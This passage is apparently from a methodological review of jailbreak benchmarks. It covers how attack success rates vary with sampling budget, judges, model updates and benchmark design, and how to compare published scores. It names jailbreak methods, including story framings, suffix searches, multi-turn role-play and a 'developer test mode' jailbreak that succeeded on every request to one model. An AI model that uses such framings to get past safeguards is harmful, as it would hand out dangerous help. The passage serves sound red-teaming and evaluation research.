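Even with matched budgets, a success rate is an estimate from a limited set of requests. DeepInception's original 32 percent success rate on Vicuna came from 16 successes in 50 requests. If those requests are a random sample of what an attacker might ask, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 21 to 46 percent. An attack that scored 40 percent on another 50 requests might therefore be no better.

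The changes that Nguyen and colleagues found are larger than this. DeepInception's 66 percent has an interval of about 52 to 78 percent, which doesn't overlap the original interval. For the rewriting attack, the intervals are about 50 to 76 percent before the change and 8 to 29 percent after it. The random choice of requests is therefore unlikely to explain either shift. But these intervals don't cover differences between runs, and each set-up was run only once.

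Taking more responses to each request doesn't make up for having few requests. In the resampling test, Llama 2 produced 5,000 responses, but its 50 percent success rate under the rubric is still based on 50 requests, with an interval from about 37 to 63 percent. With 5,000 responses, a tester would get a more precise best-of-10 rate from 500 requests than a best-of-100 rate from 50, though the best-of-100 rate is more informative about a persistent attacker.

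### Plotting success against budget

Since no single budget suits every attacker, the best way to report results is a curve that shows the success rate at each budget. Which of two attacks ranks higher can depend on the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that TAP had a higher success rate than *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*'s random changes after five responses (60.5 percent versus 43.5 percent), but a lower one after 100 (91.5 percent versus 96.0 percent). Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where random changes started behind a trained attack model but had overtaken it by 15 tries.

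The plain requests need their own curve, with the same generation settings and number of responses as the attack. The invented figures below show why.

| Responses per request | Plain request | Story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 25% | 22 points |
| 10 | 12% | 40% | 28 points |
| 100 | 30% | 48% | 18 points |

A paper that sampled 100 responses to the story but only one to the plain request would report an effect of 45 points. When both get the same number of responses, the effect is never more than 28 points. The neutral rewrite and the suffix should get the same response budgets, and papers should also report the search steps and computation for the suffix.

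For attacks with independent tries, a tester can calculate the whole curve from one set of stored responses. *Depth, Not Breadth* does this by calculating the probability that a random selection of the responses includes a success. If 4 of 100 stored responses to a request succeeded, a random ten will include at least one success about 35 percent of the time. Averaging this probability over all the requests gives the best-of-10 rate, and the same responses give the rate for any other budget up to 100. For adaptive attacks, the order of the tries matters, so the tester has to record on which try each request first succeeded.

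A curve can rise because the judge makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of failures as successes, and its errors are independent, it will record at least one success for about 40 percent of requests after 50 responses each, even if the target never gives harmful help. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge on the whole procedure, including the selection of the best response, as well as on single responses. People could also read the response behind each recorded success.

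The curve also rests on the assumption that the attacker can tell which response succeeded. Someone who asks for a forbidden recipe 100 times and gets one correct answer still has to identify it, which may be difficult without the knowledge they were asking for. The curve doesn't show which requests succeeded either, so two models can have identical curves when one fails on requests for insults and the other on requests about weapons.

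Finally, extending a curve beyond the tested budgets gives only an estimate. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* forecast its success rates from a tenth of the samples by fitting a power law, in which each doubling of the budget has a proportionally similar effect. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same pattern in models' repeated attempts at mathematical problems. Feng and colleagues instead estimate how the chance of success varies between requests. From 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

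*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow a clean power law, and attributes the law's apparent change at large numbers of attempts to fits based on small datasets. A request that never succeeded in 100 tries might have a success rate of one in 200 or one in a million, and the data can't show which. A benchmark that extends its curve beyond the number of attempts tested should label that part as a forecast.

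## Making a result repeatable

A published success rate is more convincing if other people can reproduce it. To check it, they can rerun the saved prompts on the same target, rebuild the attack from its description, or write new test items and see whether they reach the same conclusion, for instance that stories work better than suffixes on a particular model. How feasible each check is depends on the attack.

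| Attack | Rerun the same prompts | Rebuild from the description | Test the conclusion with new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suffix | Easy if the tester saved the string and the target is still available | Hard to match exactly, because a new search usually finds a different string | Needs new searches, ideally several per request |
| Story template | Easy, by filling in the saved template | Easy if the paper prints the whole template | Needs other templates, or the conclusion covers only this one |
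| Story written afresh for each request | Possible only if the tester saved the finished stories | Produces different stories, so only the average rates can match | Straightforward while the model that writes the stories stays available |

Reproducing an attack's result on one model doesn't show that the attack will work on later models. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt DeepInception, the science-fiction template, and measured an ASR of 42.0 percent on GPT-4, against 41.6 percent in the original paper. On the newer GPT-5.1, the ASR was 0. This doesn't show that GPT-5.1 resists stories in general, because testing that would take new stories.

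### Rebuilding an attack from its paper

The same project used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into code, then tested each under conditions as close as possible to those in its paper. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. The typical gap was 5.7 points in either direction, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published score to 20 above it. The researchers gave an extra round of repairs only to attacks that had fallen more than ten points short, which raises the average.

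Attacks are much easier to reproduce with the original code. On average, the 22 attacks with usable code scored about two points above their published rates, while the eight that the agents rebuilt from text alone scored about 4.5 points below. In a direct comparison on five attacks, the agents' average ASR was 66.5 percent with the papers alone and 86.3 percent when they also had the code. The difference was about 5 points for an attack that mostly fills in a template, but 49 points for GTA, which builds up its scenario over several messages. The papers had left out details such as default settings, the full background of a role and the required answer format, so a plot summary is not enough for someone else to rebuild a narrative attack.

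### How stable one success rate is

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, argue that attack success rate (ASR) is not stable. They open with a jailbreak prompt that worked on its target in 5 of 10 tries, although the method that produced it had a published ASR of 80 percent.

The two numbers conflict less than they appear to. An attack success rate (ASR) of 80 percent can mean that the method found a working prompt for 80 percent of requests, which doesn't measure how often each prompt would work again. The example also compares results on an open model with a rate published for a closed one.

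The researchers ran four attacks (PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and the random changes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*) on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard as judges. In the main comparison, requiring ten out of ten harmful verdicts for a prompt to count as a success, instead of a single harmful verdict, lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For PAIR, it fell from 96 to 80 percent.

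The drop disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, so they conclude that it came entirely from randomness in the judge. The study is good evidence that a judge can give inconsistent verdicts, but it provides little evidence on whether a prompt that worked once will work on the target again.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row can also bias the result, by excluding truly harmful responses. If a judge correctly classifies such a response 90 percent of the time, the response has only about a 35 percent chance of receiving ten harmful verdicts in ten independent checks. This may explain why Crescendo's ASR under the ten-verdict rule fell from 86 to 32 percent when the judge's temperature rose from 0 to 1. A temperature of zero avoids the problem and makes the verdicts repeatable, though they can still be wrong.

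PAIR ranked ahead of TAP throughout, and TAP ahead of the random changes. But the sample may have been very small, since the paper mentions a ten-prompt test set in its results and 1,000 prompts in its appendix. The researchers left out GCG and other suffix searches, and they tested no commercial models because that would probably have broken the providers' terms of service.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) is closer to the opening example, because its researchers collected ten new responses to each jailbreak prompt. The judge gave all ten responses the same score for most prompts, but for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A tester who took only one response to such a prompt could record either a complete failure or a complete success.

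### Publishing the spread across settings

Most attacks also require choosing settings, such as a template or the number of rounds. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) object that papers usually publish the attack success rate (ASR) for only one choice. They want researchers to report the ASR for every setting they tested and to add two measures.

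Variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

Union coverage = requests on which at least one setting succeeded ÷ requests tested

A variant sensitivity of 0 means every setting did equally well, while a value near 1 means the best setting did far better than the average one.

The researchers tested PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests, using its three templates for one, two and three rounds. The table gives results for the two target models, in percent except for variant sensitivity.

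| Setting | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, three rounds | 53 | 61 |
| Logical appeal, three rounds | 55 | 64 |
| Authority endorsement, three rounds | 69 | 75 |
| At least one of these three | 88 | 93 |
| Mean of all nine settings | 39.7 | 51.6 |
| Variant sensitivity | 0.425 | 0.312 |

On Mistral, a paper could have reported 53 or 69 percent for the same attack, depending on the template. Neither figure would have shown that 88 of the 100 requests were vulnerable to at least one template. However, the attacker gets three searches in the combined figure instead of one. Running the authority template three times would show how much of the gain comes from using different templates and how much from extra attempts.

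The second test used bijection learning, which teaches the target a made-up letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. On Mistral, the best of 36 settings succeeded on 81 percent of requests and the average setting on 16 percent, for a variant sensitivity of 0.80. Every request succeeded under at least one setting. But the best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so the model received the request in ordinary spelling. The 81 percent therefore can't be evidence that the code works, and the paper gives no success rate for plain requests to compare it with.

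Maple and colleagues accept that the success rate at the best setting is a valid measure of one threat, an attacker who uses that setting. But they argue that it isn't the only rate that matters, because a defender also needs to know about requests on which only other settings succeed.

Another weakness of variant sensitivity is that it depends on the list of settings. Adding nine useless settings to the PAIR test on Mistral would have raised the value from 0.425 to about 0.71, even though the attack would have been no weaker. Benchmark designers should therefore fix the list before testing. For narrative attacks, they could publish the ASR of each template along with the average and the union coverage, and state how many attempts each figure includes.

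### Changes in the target

Even a fully documented attack can give a different result when repeated, because the model may have changed. Many model names are aliases that a provider can point to a newer version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over nineteen months.

All nine developers examined offer names for particular versions, and a tester should use these where possible. But none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests was the one in the developer's published safety evaluation. Six of the nine had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

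The behaviour of the model behind an alias can change substantially. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of the endpoint "gpt-5-chat-latest" from August and October 2025, using conversations with a simulated user who was sliding into delusion. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing the delusion outnumbered helpful ones such as pushing back by about ten to one. In October, the balance had reversed. These weren't jailbreak tests. A different team had run the August test, so differences in procedure may have contributed to the reversal.

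The same study found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as on the ChatGPT website. Benchmark results from one may therefore not apply to the other.

To detect such changes, *RADE* (2026) proposes sending a fixed set of requests to both versions and calculating the share whose type of outcome changes, for example from refusal to answer. If ten of 100 requests go from refused to answered and ten go the other way, the ASR stays the same even though 20 percent of the outcomes have changed. *RADE* also recommends a set of new requests for each update.

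Some outcomes will change between runs even when the model has not been updated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in which results from two runs of the same version differed 2.8 or 7.0 percent of the time. Testers should therefore run the old version twice and treat the rate of disagreement between those runs as the background level.

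The company that hosts a model can change the target as well. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not include them. Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can affect its behaviour. Only one of the seven hosts examined discloses the precision for each model. A developer or host can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions added before the user's message, without outsiders seeing the change.

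A tested model may eventually become unavailable. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, though Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September. Open-weight models are easier to retest because a tester can keep a copy. Replicate, which hosts such models, also identifies each deployed version by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so testers can later confirm that they are using the same version.

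Decoding settings such as temperature need recording too, but fixing them doesn't guarantee identical answers. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at a temperature of zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fixed random seed can reduce variation within one version of a model, but it can't restore a version the provider has replaced.

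### Changes in the judge

The judge can also change between runs. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this by replacing the judge with a smaller model in one test and giving the original judge stricter scoring instructions in another. Neither test changes the responses or the scoring scale, so someone who saw only the scores could mistake the effect for a change in the target.

The remedy is to save the responses. If rescoring last year's responses with this year's judge changes the ASR, the change is due to the judge. Testing both judges on a set of human-labeled responses can then show which is more accurate.

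Content filters can also prevent commercial judges from scoring a response. In the test with stricter instructions, this happened with three of 1,498 ordinary items. Jailbreak responses would presumably trigger such filters more often, so the record should count missing verdicts separately instead of treating them as failed attacks.

### Public and private items

Developers may have trained their models on public test items. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for signs of this in ten models that filter harmful prompts. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of 145 newly written ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had a gap of only 6.5 percentage points.

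Young suggests that training on the public prompts may explain the large gap. But the new prompts also differed in kind. Many were disguised as business or research questions, and 135 of the 145 were harmful, so even a filter that had never seen any of the prompts could do worse on the new set.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that one filter got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 items from JailbreakBench. The researchers interpret this as memorisation. But JailbreakBench's 200 basic items are plain requests with no jailbreak added, and half of them are harmless. If the test used these items, a filter designed to recognise attacks may have scored zero because there were no attacks to find.

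A fairer check is to write all the items in the same way and divide them at random into a public and a private set. A model that does much better on the public set has probably trained on it. *GIM* (2026), a test of general ability, compares public and private scores for 47 model configurations. The two scores were nearly equal for every model, with a correlation of about 0.97, so there was no sign that public items had inflated any model's results.

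A jailbreak benchmark could use a public set to let outsiders examine the method and a private set for the official score. Its maintainers would still need to replace the private set from time to time, because sending the items to a provider's service reveals them to the provider.

### When an old attack still works

Some evidence suggests that published attacks become less effective over time. If this were always true, a benchmark could drop them. Huang and colleagues tested 11 jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were generally lower on newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports the same results as Franco's paper and identifies the fixed attacks that almost never worked on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 as h4rm3l, an older collection of jailbreaks that a program assembled from reusable parts.

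DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a clear counterexample. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 11 May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of the model on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request. The researchers then tried a jailbreak that somebody had written for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media. It presents the conversation as a developer's test mode without restrictions. The unchanged jailbreak succeeded on 100 percent of the requests and took about 15 minutes of work to use.

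The announcement doesn't give the number of requests or describe the judge, so another team couldn't repeat the test exactly. Even so, a result this extreme is hard to attribute to chance or a slightly lenient judge. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, by contrast, reports no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Whether an old attack still works depends on the developer, so it is worth keeping some old attacks in a benchmark.

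### What to save from each run

When a benchmark publishes only totals, nobody can correct its mistakes or use its data to answer new questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* page is more useful because it displays records for individual items. The data come from six models, 113 attack programs and 50 AdvBench requests. The examples include the finished attack prompt, the response, the judge's verdict and explanation, and the exact version of GPT-4 used as the judge. Other researchers can use records like these to score the same responses with a new judge or look for requests on which only certain attacks succeed.

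Such records also expose errors. In two of the displayed examples, the page marks Llama 3 70B as jailbroken, but the response is a refusal and the judge's explanation describes it as one. The page may combine several attacks into a single result and display a response from one that failed. A table of success rates would not have revealed this problem. The dataset also drops empty and unclear verdicts, which changes the denominator, so a complete record should keep them.

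Nguyen and colleagues point out that judges can be compared on equal terms only if they score the same saved responses. A benchmark should keep the following for every run:

| Part of the record | What to save | What others can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Date, exact version, host, numerical precision if known, system prompt, filters and decoding settings | Look for changes in the target |
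| Attack | Full template or suffix, code, every setting tried, and the model and instructions that wrote any stories | Rebuild the attack and calculate the spread across settings |
| Item | Plain request, the rule it breaks, finished prompt and harmless twin | Check that the request survived and compare conditions in pairs |
| Attempt | Its place in the sequence, the full response, and any error, empty reply or filter block | Recalculate the ASR for a different number of attempts |
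| Verdict | Judge version, instructions, temperature, threshold, raw score, explanation, any human label, and how the tester selected the response | Rescore the responses and estimate the judge's errors |

A benchmark that withholds a harmful request from the public version of these records has to remove it everywhere it appears. Stanford's page omits the original requests because access to the source dataset is restricted, but readers can work out many of them from the attack prompts and responses it displays.

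## Comparing scores from different benchmarks

Complete records let other people check a single result. It is harder to compare two published results and decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger, which is what readers usually want to do. Many published scores can't be compared this way. A 55 percent success rate, a 19.81-point fall and a price of $58 all describe resistance to jailbreaks, but they can't be converted into one another.

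### Two conditions

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate comparable quantities. The second is that each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

They illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial. If 65 percent of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40 percent on the standard one, the trial is evidence for the new treatment. But if the 65 percent figure counts survival to two years and the 40 percent figure survival to three, the comparison is worthless, because some patients die in the third year on any treatment. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise but wouldn't fix the mismatch. Medical researchers would rarely make this mistake, but comparing a best-of-392 rate with a single-attempt rate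 is much the same.

To pin down what an ASR estimates, they define a threat model with three parts:

- **Success criterion:** the rule that an ideal expert would use to decide whether a response is harmful. The judge is only an approximation of this expert.
- **Distribution of requests:** the range of things attackers might ask for, and how often they ask for each. A benchmark's list of requests is a sample from it.
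- **Conditions:** what the attacker knows, can access and can spend, and how the attack works.

Together these define the probability that a request drawn from the distribution gets a harmful response under the stated conditions. Two ASRs are conceptually coherent if comparing their probabilities would support the claim in question. They are valid if the judge and the sample of requests match the threat model closely enough.

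A precise definition isn't always useful. A benchmark could count every response containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful and measure this perfectly, but its scores wouldn't measure safety. A test can also be invalid when its definition is sensible. The researchers' example is an intelligence test in a language that some of the children don't speak.

### A procedure for comparing two scores

Before comparing two scores, a reader can write down seven things about each:

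1. The requests: how many there are, where they came from and which harms they cover.
2. The attack mix: which attacks the test includes and how much each one counts.
3. The attacker's access: one message or several, and whether the attacker sees the replies.
4. The budget: how many attempts each request gets.
5. The judge, and the definition of success it applies.
6. The unit: a percentage of requests, a percentage of attempts, a difference in points or a price.
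7. The part of the system under test: the model alone, or the model with its filters.

The reader should also write down the claim the scores are meant to support, because it determines which differences matter. If the claim compares two models, all seven entries should match. If it compares two attacks, everything except the attack should match, including the target.

Some pairs of scores can be compared directly. Cisco ran the same multi-message test on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and on. The attack success rate (ASR) was 88.30 percent with reasoning off and 43.47 percent with it on. Only the reasoning mode changed, so the comparison is fair unless the judge made more mistakes on one version.

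Other pairs of scores become comparable after rescoring. Different judges produced the 83 percent for repeated plain questions on Llama 2 7B and the 88 percent for the best jailbreak, so the five-point difference means little until one judge has scored both sets of responses.

Rescoring can't help when the requests, the attacker's access or the targets differ as well. Someone then has to run a new test.

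### Four published scores

The table applies the procedure to four real scores. For Gray Swan and FAR.AI, it uses the figures for one model each.

| | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | MLCommons 0.5 | Gray Swan | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | About 55% | 19.81-point fall | 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical weapons) | $58 (Grok 4.5) |
| Requests | AILuminate requests, rewritten | 1,200 AILuminate requests | Private items | 360 requests in five domains |
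| Attack mix | Five literary and scholarly frames | Templates and encodings | Jailbreaks from competitions | Random combinations of fixed techniques |
| Access | One message | One message | One or several messages | Fixed messages that don't adapt to replies |
| Budget | One attempt | One pass per attack | One attempt | A search through 1,000 combinations |
| Judge | Majority of three language models | One language model | Whether the safeguards break | Three ratings from one language model |
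| Unit | Share of requests | Difference between two shares | Share of attempts | Dollars per universal jailbreak |
| System | 31 models through public interfaces | 39 unnamed open-weight models | Models with safeguards | Commercial models with their developers' defences |

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and MLCommons 0.5 look easiest to compare, because both start from AILuminate requests. Even their lists of harms seem to agree. The 15 kinds of harm that Galisai and colleagues cover appear to be AILuminate's twelve hazards, with specialised advice split into elections, finance, health and law. The units differ, but the published figures are enough to convert them:

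| | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | MLCommons 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to plain requests | 3.8% | 20.1% |
| Unsafe responses under attack | 55.1% | 39.9% |
| Difference | 51.3 points | 19.8 points |

In the first row, which involves no attack, the rate of unsafe responses is five times as high in one test as in the other, even though the requests come from the same source. The difference must come from the models, the judges or the selection of requests, and any of these could also affect the rates under attack. The table therefore can't show that literary frames are stronger than templates and encodings.

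MLCommons explains that a jailbreak test needs a standard set of requests that models refuse, but its own baseline only partly meets this requirement. Its judge rated the responses to about a fifth of the plain requests as unsafe.

Rescoring both sets of responses with one judge would remove one difference, but the models would still be unmatched. Readers can't limit the comparison to models that appear in both tests, because MLCommons removed the names from its results. Running both sets of attacks on the same named models would solve this, and it should be fairly easy because each attack is a single message.

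The other two scores are further apart. Galisai and colleagues report 57.5 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests, which is closer in subject to Gray Swan's 1.4 percent for chemical weapons. But subject is only one of the seven entries. The 57.5 percent is an average over 31 models, while the 1.4 percent is for one newer model that different people attacked using different methods.

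FAR.AI's $58 price reflects the 6.3 percent of random combinations that were universal jailbreaks. That is a percentage of attacks, not of requests, so it can't be compared with the 55 percent either. The price also depends on what the attacker wants. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts it at $24 for offensive hacking alone. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, also charts an average ASR for each model. This is closer to the unit other benchmarks use, although FAR.AI tested the weaker combinations on only a few requests.

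A single organisation may use several units. Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK's AI Security Institute that ranked attackers by their number of unique breaks. The top five had 924 each, and speed decided their order. Those counts measure the contestants' performance, and they can't be converted into a model's break rate without the number of attempts.

### Models with and without filters

The last entry in the procedure is easy to overlook because a leaderboard lists only model names. Artificial Analysis, for example, leaves developers' filters in place for proprietary models but runs open-weight models without any. Its scores can be used to compare what a motivated attacker can obtain from each model, but not which model is better at refusing.

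Adding a filter can change how attacks rank as well as their overall success rate. Xu and colleagues tested several attacks on Mistral-7B with and without Llama Guard, a model that screens prompts. Without the filter, GPTFuzzer, which makes many variations on hand-written templates, succeeded 85 percent of the time, and PAIR succeeded 79.5 percent of the time. The reductions they report for Llama Guard imply rates of about 1.5 percent for GPTFuzzer and 60 percent for PAIR. The two attacks would therefore score about the same in a benchmark of models without a filter, but GPTFuzzer would rarely succeed in one that used Llama Guard.

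Outsiders often can't tell whether they are testing a model alone or a model with its provider's filters. Cisco describes its results as the behaviour of base models, but it tested closed models through their providers' interfaces, where a provider may already be filtering.

### One message or a whole conversation

In a report published in May 2026, Cisco examined whether a model that resists single messages also resists an attacker who keeps talking. It tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, giving each one 2,006 single-message prompts. It also ran 6,986 multi-message attacks in total across the models, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies.

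The table gives some of the results. The single-message figures for the two Nova models follow from Cisco's published differences.

| Model | Single message | Several messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 points |
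| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 points |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 points |

Eight of the 15 models had a difference of more than 15 points in either direction. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest ASR in the multi-message test, although its single-message rate was far above those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Chance can't explain shifts this large. GPT-5.4 would have faced about 466 of the multi-message attacks, so its score of 24.68 percent has a margin of error of roughly four points. Each conversation contained about five attacks, and if those all succeeded or failed together, the margin would be nearer nine points. GPT-5.4's score rose by 22 points, which exceeds both margins.

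The differences still don't measure the effect of having a conversation. Cisco's "paired" design pairs the models, but Cisco doesn't say that the two tests used the same harmful requests, and the topics it lists for them differ. Those for single messages include hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while those for conversations include murder, bomb threats and the extraction of hidden prompts. Cisco also chose the prompts partly for their high success rates.

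The results for the Nova models are further evidence of a mismatch. An attacker allowed several messages can stop after one, so if the requests and opening prompts are the same, allowing more messages should hardly lower the success rate. Nova Lite's success rate fell by 34.74 points, which suggests that the single-message set contained tricks that worked on the model and were missing from the conversations.

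Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers conclude that models need more testing and outside protection. Its figures may still be accurate, but outsiders can do little to check them. The analysis took its success labels from an earlier process, and the report doesn't specify how much of that labelling was done by people.

The report supports testing role-play over whole conversations but provides only weak evidence about what such a test would find. Role-play had the highest average ASR of the five multi-message strategies, at 29.89 percent, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.04 percent. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy.

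In the single-message test, the most successful type of prompt was "Imposter AI", apparently a kind of impersonation, at 37.50 percent. The requests and the selection of prompts probably differed from those in the multi-message test, so this result doesn't show that a character works better in one message than in many. A proper test would give the same model the same character and harmful request, once in a single message and once spread over several. Both versions would need the same judge and the same number of replies from the model.

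Until someone runs that test, a single-message role-play score can't substitute for a conversational one. In a conversation, an attacker can establish a character before asking for anything harmful, and a single-message benchmark doesn't test this.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Two benchmarks can give the same ASR for each model on each attack family and still rank the models differently on safety. In this invented example, the rankings differ because one benchmark consists mostly of narrative attacks and the other mostly of adversarial suffixes.

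| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| ASR for narrative attacks | 30% | 10% |
| ASR for suffix attacks | 5% | 20% |
| Total in benchmark 1 (80% narrative, 20% suffix) | 25% | 12% |
| Total in benchmark 2 (20% narrative, 80% suffix) | 10% | 18% |

Model D looks twice as safe as model C in benchmark 1 and considerably less safe in benchmark 2. If *w* is the share of narrative attacks, the total for any mix is:

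Total ASR = *w* × narrative ASR + (1 − *w*) × suffix ASR

The two models tie when *w* is 15 ÷ 35, or about 43 percent. Model D has the lower total when the narrative share is above that, and model C does when it is below.

Both totals are correct, but they estimate different quantities because the benchmarks assume different attackers, so they fail the test of conceptual coherence. Someone who knows which attackers to expect can choose the weights accordingly. An attacker who can pick whichever family works better would succeed on at least 30 percent of requests against model C and at least 20 percent against model D, which favours D.

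This can also happen with real results. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models. Averaged over the attacks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ASR of 23.2 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 23.6 percent. (The paper's text puts Claude at about 17 percent, but its results for the individual attacks average 23.2.) However, individual attacks had very different success rates on the two models. ReNeLLM, the scenario-based attack, succeeded 79.5 percent of the time on Claude and 27 percent on Gemini, while GPTFuzzer succeeded 1 percent of the time on Claude and 64 percent on Gemini.

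If ReNeLLM made up half of the test and the other 12 attacks made up the rest, Claude's total would be 49 percent and Gemini's 25 percent. If GPTFuzzer made up half instead, Claude's total would be 13 percent and Gemini's 42 percent.

### Rescoring with one judge

When two studies have saved their responses, the easiest way to make their scores more comparable is to run one judge over both sets. This requires no new attacks and works even if a target model is no longer available. Goel and colleagues want testers to keep records for auditors, including a log of every prompt and response with its time, model version and attack settings. That log would be enough for most rescoring.

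Using a single judge makes the scores consistent, but the ranking of models may still depend on which judge is used. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT scored it at 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet, which reverses the ranking.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *TeleAI-Safety*, using 19 judges to score attacks on Vicuna-7B. Depending on the judge, the ASR ranged from 0 to 95 percent for GCG, the suffix attack, and from 2 to 96 percent for DeepInception, the science-fiction scenario. Eleven judges scored the narrative attack higher, seven scored the suffix attack higher, and one scored them equally. Two models from the same developer differed by 31 points on GCG, with DeepSeek-R1 at 60 percent and DeepSeek-V3 at 91 percent.

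The rates for Vicuna in the paper's comparison of models match the averages over all 19 judges, so its 58 percent for GCG mixes many definitions of success. It would be safer to rescore with two or three judges that people have checked on both kinds of attack, and to trust the ranking only if all of them agree.

### Common frameworks and reference models

A common test framework runs every attack through the same code. Xu and colleagues' framework, Security Cube, covers 13 attacks and 5 defences. TeleAI-Safety includes 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 judges.

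Security Cube also reports how many tokens attacks use and how stable they are. On Llama 3 8B, ReNeLLM used an average of 5,682 tokens, while LLM-Adaptive, which searches for an effective prompt, used 444,005. Readers therefore get a success rate and a token count for the same attack on the same model, which they can't get by combining FAR.AI's price with another benchmark's success rate.

To measure stability, the researchers generated ten prompts for each of 12 questions. The standard deviation of the outcomes averaged 0.44 for ReNeLLM, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a yes-or-no result, and 0.03 for LLM-Adaptive. ReNeLLM often succeeded with one prompt and failed with the next, so extra attempts would raise its score a lot, but they would barely change LLM-Adaptive's. If two benchmarks allow different numbers of attempts, the difference can therefore distort some attacks' scores much more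 than others'.

Even within one framework, averages can cover different sets of attacks. TeleAI-Safety's averages cover 15 attacks for closed models and 19 for open ones, because four of the attacks ran only on the open models. Limiting the open models to the 15 shared attacks lowers their overall average only from about 42 to 40 percent. The closed models, at 32 percent, still look safer, though Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to content filters on those models. Smaller differences can reverse. Qwen 1.5 looks slightly safer than Qwen 2.5 over all 19 attacks, at 37 percent against 39, but slightly less safe over the shared 15, at 38 against 37.

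Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a standard set-up isn't enough to make scores comparable. In HarmBench, the measured attack success rate (ASR) fell as target models wrote longer responses, so its designers fixed the length. More text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's accuracy changed with length. Fixing the length makes the test uniform but doesn't correct this possible fault in the judge.

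To link two frameworks, testers can run the same reference model through both. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already appears in both Security Cube and TeleAI-Safety, which share several attacks:

| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Security Cube | TeleAI-Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 87.5% | 38% |
| ReNeLLM | 82% | 33% |
| PAIR | 51% | 58% |
| CipherChat (encoded requests) | 14% | 34% |

Readers cannot convert scores between Security Cube and TeleAI-Safety because the ratio between them varies by attack. Security Cube's score is about two and a half times TeleAI-Safety's for ReNeLLM but less than half of it for CipherChat. PAIR is the strongest of the four attacks in one framework and the third strongest in the other. Greater strictness in one framework would not explain these differences, since it would lower all of that framework's scores by a similar proportion.

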